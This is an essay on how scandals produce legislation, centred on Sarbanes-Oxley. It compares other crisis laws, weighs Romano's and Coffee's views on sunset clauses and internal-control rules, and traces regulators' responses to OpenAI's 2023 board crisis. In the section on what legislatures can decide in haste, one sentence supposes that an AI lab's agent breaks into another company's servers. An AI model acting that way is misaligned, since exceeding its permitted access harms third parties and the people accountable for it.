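The ideas about auditing were older than Enron. In 2000 a panel on audit effectiveness found the profession's self-regulation insufficient, and its chairman repeated the criticism to Sarbanes's committee. The section creating the board drew heavily on an earlier bill by Senators Christopher Dodd and Jon Corzine. Some of the limits on consulting were existing SEC rules that the bill wrote into statute. Because of this preparation, the SEC Historical Society rejects the charge that Congress threw the law together, although it went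 from drafting to enactment in under six months.

The SEC acted without waiting for Congress. On 26 June, the day after WorldCom's disclosure, it published its own proposal for an auditing board. Two days later it ordered the top executives of companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue to certify their reports personally. Jickling's comparison of the proposals shows that the SEC could propose a board under its existing authority, but needed legislation before it could itself bar people who had broken securities law from serving as directors of public companies.

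The SEC Historical Society believes the weaker House bill would probably have been the basis for reform if the scandals had ended with Enron. That claim can't be tested, but it is plausible because Democrats had only a narrow majority in the Senate and the White House preferred the House bill. Sarbanes was also lucky that control of the Senate had changed hands in June 2001, making him committee chairman in place of Phil Gramm. Gramm was an advocate of deregulation whose wife sat on Enron's board, and he voted against Sarbanes's bill in committee.

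### Four later scandals

| Case | First shock | Later shock | Law signed | Days from first shock | Days from later shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's losses, 16 October 2001 | WorldCom, 25 June 2002 | 30 July 2002 | 287 | 35 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Goldman Sachs hearing, 27 April 2010 | 21 July 2010 | 674 | 85 |
| German financial market law | Wirecard's missing cash, 18 June 2020 | None of similar size | 3 June 2021 | 350 | – |
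| US aircraft certification law | Lion Air crash, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines crash, 10 March 2019 | 27 December 2020 | 790 | 658 |
| California privacy law | Cambridge Analytica, 17 March 2018 | None of similar size | 28 June 2018 | 103 | – |
| General US federal privacy law | Cambridge Analytica, 17 March 2018 | None of similar size | None in response | – | – |

Within 18 days of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, Congress gave the Treasury $700 billion to support the financial system, but new rules for banks took far longer. The House passed its bill in December 2009, and in April 2010 Senate Republicans were blocking debate to win concessions. On 16 April the SEC sued Goldman Sachs for fraud. Eleven days later Senator Carl Levin spent about 11 hours questioning the bank's executives about emails in which staff disparaged investments the bank was selling to clients.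 Republicans let the debate begin the next day.

The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee make this hearing a central example in their book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to Prospect's review of the book, *A right good scandal* (2026), they argue that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill's content, but the hearing made opposing it politically riskier. The order of events supports their argument, but the SEC's lawsuit and the approaching elections also favored the bill, and the dates don't show how much each mattered. Unlike the WorldCom disclosure, Levin's hearing was planned by a supporter of reform. Parts of the eventual law were older than the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer agency for financial products in 2007.

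Germany passed a new law after a single scandal. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in the country's leading share index, said its auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. The company filed for insolvency a week later. The scandal also embarrassed BaFin, the national financial regulator, which had responded to earlier press reports of fraud by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. The finance ministry wrote a bill that autumn, and parliament passed it in May 2021. The law gave BaFin direct power to investigate company accounts, which a private body had previously examined first, and made auditors liable for larger sums. The governing coalition had a secure majority in the lower house, so its opponents could not delay the bill the way US senators can.

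The US aircraft law took the longest of the five to pass. Three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress had passed a law that expanded the role of manufacturers' employees in certifying aircraft. Regulators grounded the plane within three days of the second crash, but legislators waited for investigations, including a House committee inquiry that reported in September 2020. The resulting law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical software and gives the agency more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. It passed as part of a large year-end spending bill that Congress was under strong pressure to pass.

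On 17 March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's chief executive testified to Congress within four weeks. On 24 July 2019, 16 months after the reports, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty, which it could impose because Facebook had broken a 2012 settlement. Congress passed no general privacy law in response. A bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's law.

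California had passed that law within 103 days of the reports. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had begun a campaign in 2017 to put a privacy law to the state's voters, and he had collected more than 600,000 signatures. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his proposal if legislators passed an acceptable alternative by 28 June, the last day he could do so. Businesses disliked both options, but laws passed by voters are much harder to amend than ordinary statutes. On 28 June both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it, and the governor signed it.

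### Why some windows open and others close

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes two common accounts of US financial laws, and Sarbanes-Oxley fits neither well. In the first, activists exploit a crisis that neither they nor legislators fully understand, but Sarbanes's committee had taken evidence from dozens of specialists before WorldCom's disclosure. In the second, established interest groups write the law with little input from anyone else, but the accounting profession, a powerful interest group, lost much of its power to regulate itself. Theories of how governments choose their priorities are more helpful, though they differ on what a scandal does.

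The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. The public becomes alarmed about a problem and eager to solve it, then learns what a solution would require and loses interest, usually before anyone has solved it. Enron was following this pattern by the spring of 2002, until WorldCom restarted the cycle. The federal response to Cambridge Analytica also fits. The aircraft law fits less well, because Congress passed it 21 months after the second crash, when the pandemic dominated the news. A few committee members and the victims' families had kept working on it after most of the public lost interest. Downs's theory explains why support for a law fades, but it explains less about bills that need little public attention to pass.

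The political scientist John Kingdon published the idea of policy windows, in which problem, proposal and political will coincide, in 1984. California in June 2018 is close to a textbook case, and it even had what Kingdon called a "policy entrepreneur", someone who promotes a proposal and waits for a suitable moment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is another. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and it was struggling under more than 3,000 amendments when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance appeared in June 2013, as Prospect recounts. The European Parliament backed it overwhelmingly in March 2014, but final adoption took until April 2016 because the member states also had to agree.

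The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that observers usually recognise a policy window only after a law has passed. One way to make the theory testable is to ask whether a proposal existed before the shock. For Sarbanes-Oxley, the answer depends on which shock is meant, since a draft was ready before WorldCom but not before Enron. In Germany, the ministry wrote its bill after Wirecard collapsed, and the window stayed open long enough to pass it.

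Birkland's work on focusing events explains how a scandal reaches the political agenda better than it explains whether a law passes. Congress held hearings on Enron, Cambridge Analytica and the MAX crashes within weeks or a few months, but only Enron and the MAX crashes led to federal laws. A forecaster can therefore expect hearings after a similar scandal, but they may predict little about whether legislation will follow.

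Banner found in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997) that most major securities regulation in England and the United States over three centuries came soon after crashes. Every 18th-century English measure followed a sustained fall in prices, as did New York's law of 1792 and the federal securities laws of the 1930s. He argues that people were always suspicious of speculators, but many opposed restrictions while rising prices were making them money, and much of that opposition disappeared when prices fell.

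Banner called the pattern "a general trend, not an absolute rule", and he did not count the crashes that led to nothing. His explanation fits Sarbanes-Oxley, because the Dow Jones index fell 390 points on the day House and Senate negotiators first met. The slump made reform easier, but it did not determine the timing, because US shares had already been falling for more than two years. Dodd-Frank also followed a crash. The German law did not depend on one, because Wirecard's shares collapsed while the wider market was recovering from its fall earlier in 2020.

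### Counts across many cases

Two larger studies support a link between crises and new rules, with qualifications. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important US banking statutes enacted between 1927 and 2010. Ten of them (40%) were enacted during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end, though those periods make up only a quarter of the years in the sample.

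In one test, Romano finds that crisis-driven statutes cluster in time, but the study defines a statute as crisis-driven by its date, so some clustering is inevitable. A second test avoids this problem by pooling all 25 statutes. In that test, the estimated odds of a new banking statute were nearly four times as high in a crisis year as in other years (p = 0.013). Romano does not claim to have shown causation, and three crises are few to generalise from, especially when one of them, the savings and loan crisis, lasted from 1984 to 1991.

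Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 falls outside that sample, and it led to no comparable law. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to recover pay from the executives of failed banks, a wider margin than the committee had given the Sarbanes bill. By then the government had guaranteed the bank's deposits and the panic was subsiding. No failure of similar scale followed the vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

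In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) used newspapers and legal records from 26 countries to identify 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations, including some voluntary codes, between 1800 and 2015. Across the whole sample, past scandals improved forecasts of new regulation beyond what past regulation alone predicted. When each country was tested separately, the relationship was statistically significant in 14 of the 26.

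That relationship appeared only after 1946 and vanished in the early 1970s, which is a problem for anyone forecasting today. Hail and colleagues suggest that scandals and regulations have since become too frequent for the test to separate them. The 26 countries together averaged about 33 scandals and 15 regulations a year from 1970, up from about 4 and 2 before. Even if that is right, the study cannot confirm that scandals still lead to regulation. Its reliance on newspapers may also exaggerate the link in any period, because the scandals that reporters cover most are also the ones that politicians notice.

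The clearest contrary evidence concerns natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries that had reported their progress under a UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and emergency preparation. The study compares the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards that the country suffered in the earlier period. It measures those hazards by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-term average.

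Most countries (63) reported progress, but those hit unusually hard by disasters did not improve more than the rest, which suggests that disasters do not generally drive reform. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, even when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and the type of hazard. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their 30-year averages. Chile then reported one of the largest improvements in the sample, while Japan, whose losses included those from the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, reported no change.

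The study is a limited guide to legislation because governments graded their own work and the scores do not record whether a legislature passed a law. Averaging over several years also hides the effect of any single event. Japan's average score did not move, for instance, even though the country created a new nuclear regulator by statute in 2012. The results therefore don't rule out that particular disasters cause particular laws. But they do show that researchers who start with famous reforms and look back for the event that prompted them will miss the disasters after which little changed.

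### How far disasters resemble company failures

The weak results that Nohrstedt and colleagues found for natural disasters cannot be applied directly to corporate scandals, where blame is clearer and opposition to new laws is stronger. A natural disaster is usually not caused by one person. After a flood, officials have to spend money and attention on recovery, and voters may disagree about whether anyone was to blame. A corporate scandal produces emails, the names of people to blame and sometimes a criminal trial. It also threatens an industry that can afford lobbyists, whereas few companies organise to oppose better flood warnings.

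Oil spills share features of both. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days later. After the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the House passed a drilling safety bill within about three months, but the Senate never voted on it. By October, the Interior Department had used its existing powers to write stricter drilling rules. This may have reduced the pressure for a new law, though partisan division in the Senate would probably have stopped the bill anyway.

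A company's guilt can even work against reform if the public decides that punishing the offender is enough. Prospect describes how Americans reacted to the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In a survey soon afterwards, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Many Republicans saw the collapse as the work of one dishonest founder, who was also a prominent donor to the Democrats. Culpepper and Lee attribute the difference from Dodd-Frank to how firmly people already held their views. Most voters in 2010 knew they did not understand financial regulation and were open to persuasion, whereas beliefs about crypto followed party lines. Prospect's reviewer doubts that scandals can still unite the public and points out that the book's best examples are at least ten years old.

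### The conditions that recur

Having a draft already written seems to affect how quickly a law passes more than whether it passes. Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California's privacy law were each drafted before the event that ended the deadlock, and became law between 35 and 103 days after it. The German law and the US aircraft law, which officials and legislators wrote after the shock, took 350 and 658 days. These are only five cases, and the choice of Levin's hearing as the decisive event for Dodd-Frank relies partly on hindsight. The failed federal privacy bill and the bankers' pay bill show that even a popular draft can fail to become law.

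A second shock helped where opponents could block a vote, as they could in the US Senate in 2002 and 2010. Germany's government did not need one because it had the votes. In California, the deadline for withdrawing Mactaggart's initiative served the same purpose by giving legislators a reason not to delay. The spending bill at the end of 2020 gave supporters of the aircraft law a similar opportunity. Forecasters should therefore look for deadlines and must-pass bills as well as further scandals.

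All five laws followed a scandal with an identifiable culprit, but several scandals with culprits as easy to identify as Enron, including Facebook, BP and FTX, did not lead to a new law. Having a culprit probably helps to bring about hearings and penalties, but the evidence that it leads to a new law is much weaker.

Weakened industry opposition better distinguishes the scandals that led to laws from those that didn't. By July 2002 Arthur Andersen had a criminal conviction, and the accounting profession had little credibility left to defend self-regulation. Two years earlier, the profession had enough support in Congress to make the SEC soften its plan to restrict auditors' consulting. Facebook abandoned its campaign against the California initiative within a month of the scandal, while in Washington companies could keep arguing over the terms of a federal law without consequence. However,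 analysts often infer that an industry was weak because it lost. Dated public signs, such as a company withdrawing from a lobbying campaign or senators from both parties voting for a bill in committee, are a fairer test because they can be recorded before anyone knows the outcome.

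## Are laws made in a crisis worse than other laws?

The accounting profession and big business were weak in 2002, which helped Sarbanes-Oxley pass but also sidelined the people most likely to point out the bill's mistakes. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) argued that Congress had attached old, ready-made proposals to the Act even though most of the available research suggested they would not work.

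### Four mandates and the research behind them

Romano criticised only four "mandates" in the Act that told companies how to run themselves, a subject that Congress had mostly left to the states. She did not criticise the new board that supervises auditors, for example.

| Mandate | Research reviewed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit | 16 studies | 10 found no benefit from full independence, 5 found one, and 1 had inconsistent results |
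| Auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit | 25 studies | 19 gave no support for a ban on the large audit firms, including 3 in which the services improved audits; 5 found harm, and 1 found it in only one version of its model |
| Companies may not lend to their executives | 1 study of 70 firms | Loans for buying shares slightly increased executives' shareholdings |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts | 2 studies of share prices | One found no reaction, and the other found gains for banks that certified early |

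The most extensive research was on the other services that auditors provide to the companies they audit. Most of these studies measured how much an auditor earned from consulting for a client and looked for signs of a poor audit, such as accounts that the company later had to correct. The best-known study to find harm did not hold up when other researchers refined its model. The 2000 panel on audit effectiveness reviewed 126 audits. In 37 of them, the auditor also provided services other than tax work, and the panel found no case where those services had damaged the audit.

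The case against the other mandates is weaker. Romano dismissed three of the five favourable studies of audit committees as methodologically flawed. She called the loan ban "self-evidently" a mistake, but the only study of loans did not examine whether companies had a cheaper way to increase executives' shareholdings. She accepted that the two certification studies had conflicting results, and that much of the research she cited was not available to Congress in 2002.

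Counting studies also has limits. A small study can miss a real effect, and one of the 25 on auditors' services covered only 47 bankrupt companies. Most of the research looked for an average effect across many firms, whereas Congress was trying to prevent rare frauds as large as Enron's. A rule could make little difference at a typical company and still stop an occasional disaster, though this would be hard to prove.

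Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that the research was more favourable to the Act than Romano had allowed. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, also defended the Act while conceding that the drafting was uneven and that Congress had skipped some of the usual scrutiny. He thought the Act had improved corporate governance, but that nobody yet had the data to say whether some of its provisions were worth their cost.

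Some of the mandates were more rushed than others. Senators replaced the committee's disclosure rule with the loan ban without debating the change. But Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting as early as the 1970s, and the SEC had fought over it in 2000. Legislators had plenty of time to learn about that proposal, even if they ignored the studies.

A later article by Romano, *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, makes it harder to blame bad laws on the crisis atmosphere alone. Romano argues that the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis by encouraging banks everywhere to buy the same mortgage-related assets. Yet specialists negotiated the second accord between 1998 and 2004, under little public pressure. She argues that finance changes too quickly for any regulator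 to predict what a rule will do. If she is right, rules that experts write calmly can fail too. Romano doesn't systematically compare the results of crisis laws with those of laws passed in quieter times in either article, so her work shows how a crisis law can go wrong but not that such laws are worse on average.

### Sunset clauses

*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a pattern in which Congress legislates in a crisis with little information, picks "off-the-rack solutions", and then finds the law hard to revise. An amendment normally has to pass both chambers and win the president's approval, which gives its opponents several chances to block it.

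Romano proposed letting companies opt out of the four existing mandates by shareholder vote, or repealing most of the mandates. She recommended that future emergency laws include a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. By that date the panic should be over and investigators should know more about what caused it.

In the later article, Romano set out how the review should work. The law would expire after five or six years and state from the start how to judge its success. A panel of independent experts would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees did nothing by a deadline, the full chamber would automatically vote on the recommendation. She feared that legislators would otherwise treat the review as a formality. She also wanted regulators to exempt some firms from a new rule so researchers could compare them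 with the rest.

In the late 1970s, 35 US state legislatures adopted sunset clauses for government agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and several states gave up the reviews because they took too much time. The federal regulator of commodity futures has survived repeated reviews since 1974. Blackman (2011) points out in *Regulating After Crises* that the USA Patriot Act, passed less than a year before Sarbanes-Oxley, set expiry dates for some of its most controversial powers. In 2006 Congress made most of those powers permanent.

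This record suggests that sunset reviews rarely end a major programme, but it is weaker evidence that they improve one. Spence and Prentice objected that Romano had no empirical evidence that sunset clauses do more good than harm. She replied that there were only a few studies, most of them qualitative, but that their findings were positive.

Legislators also have a reason to leave out sunset clauses, which give a later majority the chance to undo their work. Romano thinks this particularly concerned the Democrats when they passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They had large majorities that they were unlikely to keep, and the act contained provisions that might not have survived a separate vote.

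### Coffee's objection

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, believes that sunset clauses would help the industries that a crisis law is meant to restrain. He builds on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why large groups struggle to organise. Millions of investors each gain a little from a financial rule, so few will campaign for it, while the firms that bear the cost have good reason to keep lobbying. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* gives a similar explanation of why restrictive financial laws rarely pass without a scandal or crisis.

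A determined politician can pass a law while a crash holds the public's attention, but the lobbying continues after that attention fades. Coffee calls what follows the "regulatory sine curve". As *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) summarises it, regulators implement the law with less and less conviction, enforcement is weak, and legislators eventually cut the law back. A sunset clause would schedule the renewal vote for the low point of this curve. The industry could then end the law by blocking renewal, without needing a majority to repeal it.

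Coffee also thinks that regulators correct most excesses without a sunset clause, for instance by granting exemptions. He sees too little reform as the greater danger after a crisis. Coffee (2018) found that US financial regulation had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since the JOBS Act of 2012, which relaxed the rules for companies raising money. He wrote that legislators had already weakened what may have been Dodd-Frank's most useful provision, the stress tests that examine whether a bank could survive a severe downturn.

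The slow implementation of Dodd-Frank fits both theories. The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass* reports that after four years regulators had missed 45% of the law's 280 deadlines. They had completed about half of the 398 rules it required and had yet to propose another quarter. Coffee would expect such delays as the industry worked to weaken the law. But Congress had also given the agencies an enormous amount of work and little time to do it, as Romano complained.

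Romano's main reply to Coffee is that investors do have organised allies. Labour unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies lobby on financial rules, and businesses often disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She adds that an industry would find it harder to dominate a public review in Congress than technical rule-writing inside an agency.

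She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, because he expects agencies both to weaken good laws under pressure from industry and to repair bad ones. But the two claims are compatible, because a company that wants to save money will lobby against useful and useless rules alike, and may defeat both.

One way to reduce the disagreement is to change what happens if Congress fails to act. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, worried that a minority in Congress could use a sunset clause to kill a programme the majority supported. He proposed that Congress be required to vote on the reviewers' advice, and that the programme continue unless Congress adopted a change. Romano would let the law expire but limit debate, so that a minority could not block its renewal. Breyer's version answers Coffee's objection better, but it puts less pressure on Congress to fix a bad law.

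### The evidence on internal controls

Much of the later argument about Sarbanes-Oxley concerns Section 404. It requires managers to report on their company's internal controls, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. An outside auditor must attest to that report. Congress copied the idea from a 1991 banking law. According to Romano, nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size.

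Early estimates of its cost were unreliable. In one survey, finance executives expected the auditor's new task to raise their audit fees by an average of 38%, but only ten small companies took part, 3% of those invited.

The rule's staggered start later allowed a better test. The SEC required most US companies to comply from late 2004 but let those with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million wait. Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, compared companies on either side of that line in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*. Companies just above and just below $75 million should be very similar, so a difference that appears once only the larger ones have to comply is probably due to the rule.

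Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of the small companies that had to comply. This supports Romano's complaint about applying one template to every company. It is also stronger evidence than most of the studies she reviewed in 2005, because Iliev's comparison comes close to an experiment.

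The results apply only to companies near the threshold. Much of the work of documenting controls costs about the same for a company of any size, so an expense that hurts a company worth $80 million may hardly matter to one the size of WorldCom. The study also covers the first years of the rule, before regulators simplified the auditors' instructions in 2007. A company's share price reflects what its own investors expect to gain or lose, so it leaves out any benefit to other investors if fraud becomes rarer across the market.

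*SOX after Ten Years*, a 2014 review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard, covered more than 120 papers on the whole Act. They found that the direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, but had declined over time. The quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved. The research was inconclusive on whether the Act had discouraged companies from taking risks and whether it had benefited society overall.

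Their review could not establish that the Act caused the better reporting. Most of its provisions applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, just after Arthur Andersen had collapsed and while stock exchanges were tightening their own rules. Researchers therefore had no similar group of unaffected US companies for comparison. Neither study tested Romano's remedy, a sunset clause, so they offer only indirect evidence on it.

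The later history of Section 404 shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Coffee cites the revision of the auditors' instructions as proof that regulators can correct a flawed rule. Romano answers that they acted under pressure from Congress, and that it took eight years and a new statute to exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's check. The JOBS Act then gave many newly listed companies up to five years' relief from the same check. Such exemptions could be read as Romano's overdue corrections or as Coffee's erosion. Deciding between these readings requires knowing whether the rule was worth its cost at the exempted companies, which researchers don't know for most of them. Coates and Srinivasan found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had survived almost intact after a decade, which is less erosion than Coffee's curve would suggest.

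### What a legislature can safely decide in haste

Legislators who have to act quickly can still choose provisions whose mistakes would do little harm or be easy to reverse. A duty to preserve records is among the safest, because the company only has to keep what it already has, and evidence destroyed during a long debate cannot be recovered. Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley does not extend to its penalties for destroying documents.

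Reporting duties are usually safe too, and they supply facts that a later review will need. Romano preferred the original plan to disclose executive loans, because investors could then have challenged the bad loans without losing the useful ones. Section 404 is also a reporting rule on paper, but it became expensive because auditors had to judge each company's controls, under instructions that regulators later had to simplify. Similarly, a frontier AI lab can report that one of its agents has broken into another company's servers as soon as it knows the facts, but certifying that its agents are under control is much harder if experts have not agreed on a test.

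Temporary powers let officials act while they are still learning what went wrong. An expiry date limits the damage from a poorly designed power, but it doesn't prevent harm before that date. A legislature may also make the power permanent later, as Congress did with temporary powers in the Patriot Act.

Detailed technical mandates are the riskiest provisions to write in a hurry because they depend most on knowledge that legislators don't yet have. They are also harder to correct once they are law. Before 2002, stock exchange and SEC rules already covered independent audit committees and consulting by auditors, and the exchanges and the SEC could have revised those rules more easily than Congress can amend an act. Fixed compliance costs can also protect large firms from smaller competitors, a concern critics raise about AI companies that support regulation.

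A legislature can instead set the goal, leave the details to a regulator with a realistic deadline, and apply the rule to the largest companies first. The delay for small companies under Section 404 spared them the early costs and made Iliev's comparison possible.

Romano's and Coffee's arguments also suggest different expiry rules for different provisions. An emergency power to halt a company's work can reasonably lapse unless legislators renew it, because the company has a strong reason to remind them of the date. Breyer's compulsory vote is safer for a rule that protects a large, unorganised public, because the rule stays in force if Congress does nothing.

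## What do governments do when the crisis is about who runs the company?

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. They accused nobody of breaking the law, and no product had failed. Four days later, before any authority had taken a binding step, OpenAI announced that he was coming back. A crisis like this gives a regulator nothing obvious to halt and ends before a legislature can act. Authorities in the United States and Europe still spent up to two years on questions the dismissal had raised, each using a law written for another purpose.

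### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision that drew on both companies' internal documents.

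Microsoft was the largest investor, with agreements worth $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on any of OpenAI's boards. Investors had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial stake. A company wholly owned by the nonprofit controlled strategy and daily management.

Six directors of the nonprofit therefore had the final say. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside the company. The board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the announcement.

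The directors had the legal power to do this, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. On the evening of 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On 21 November Microsoft publicly promised a job to any of them who wanted one. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return, that Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

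No official had a say in any of this, and none had the power to support the directors or to overrule them.

### Investors and competition

Regulators and law enforcement, including the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, questioned OpenAI executives that November, according to Quartz. In December the SEC sent the company a subpoena and asked its senior officials to preserve internal documents, according to Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

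The SEC investigated whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The company had no publicly traded shares, but the law also protects private investors, as PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors* explains. A chief executive who had kept things from his directors might have kept them from investors too. But the agency had reportedly not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading, and some of the Journal's sources described the inquiry as a predictable reaction to the board's accusation.

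No outcome of the SEC's inquiry has become public. The agency can close a case without announcing it, so it may have closed this one.

OpenAI's nonprofit board commissioned its own review from the law firm WilmerHale. The review concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", Heath reported in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI's board after investigation into sudden firing*. According to the summary OpenAI released, the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and had nothing to do with product safety or statements to investors. The company did not publish the full report, and the board that received it had taken over as a result of Altman's return.

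British officials were more interested in Microsoft. On 8 December 2023 the CMA asked for comments on whether the events of November had changed how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. UK merger law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: "material influence" over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice ("de facto control"), and a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger, even if no shares change hands.

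The CMA believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft eventually agreed. But the time limit for reviewing that change had passed. The CMA took no action in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and it looked again in February 2023 but decided not to investigate. By the time of the crisis, it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

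Altman's return was the main reason to suspect that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI. *Microsoft & OpenAI*, from the German news site heise online, called Microsoft's ability to decide who led its partner a clear sign of such control. After reading the internal documents, the CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had barely communicated with the directors directly, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA accepted, however, that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

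The rest of the decision was about commercial dependence, and the evidence kept changing. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. In September 2024, when OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft had a large stake, it submitted a new description of Microsoft's position in five critical inputs. The published version leaves out the details. In January 2025 the two companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, which weakened the case for finding control.

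On 5 March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, so the CMA had no jurisdiction. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March and closed the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work.

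Critics saw the outcome as a retreat. The campaign group Foxglove said the regulator had been "defanged", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The law firm Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the decision, but its *Open and shut?* suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review while the government was focused on growth and investment. It also suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI may have changed their partnership partly because of the investigation. In December 2023, for example, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, a right it gave up the following July. If the investigation influenced that choice, the CMA affected OpenAI's governance without issuing an order.

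Other competition authorities also examined the partnership. Germany's cartel office decided in September 2023 that it would have to look at the partnership again if Microsoft's influence grew, and it published a summary of the decision on 15 November, two days before the dismissal. Article 19 (2024), a freedom of expression group, argued in a submission to the CMA that events at OpenAI appeared to have met that condition. The European Commission said in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under EU merger law, which applies when one company gains lasting control of another. In June it concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

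In the same month that the Commission announced its check, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. FTC staff warned in a report a year later that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled workers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The study was separate from the consumer protection investigation that the agency began in 2026.

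| Authority | First known step | Question its law let it ask | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Subpoena, December 2023 | Did OpenAI mislead investors? | None made public |
| CMA | Call for comments, 8 December 2023 | Had Microsoft gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy? | No jurisdiction, 5 March 2025 |
| European Commission | Announcement of a check, 9 January 2024 | Had Microsoft gained lasting control of OpenAI? | No, June 2024 |
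| FTC | Orders for information, 25 January 2024 | How do partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs affect competition? | Staff report, 17 January 2025 |

The first binding act was a demand for information, but it is unclear whether the SEC or the CMA issued it. The exact date of the SEC's subpoena is not public. OpenAI answered a compulsory notice from the CMA on 20 December 2023, so at least one authority had issued a binding demand within 33 days of the dismissal. Outsiders learned about the subpoena in February 2024 and about the notice only in April 2025, when the CMA published its full decision.

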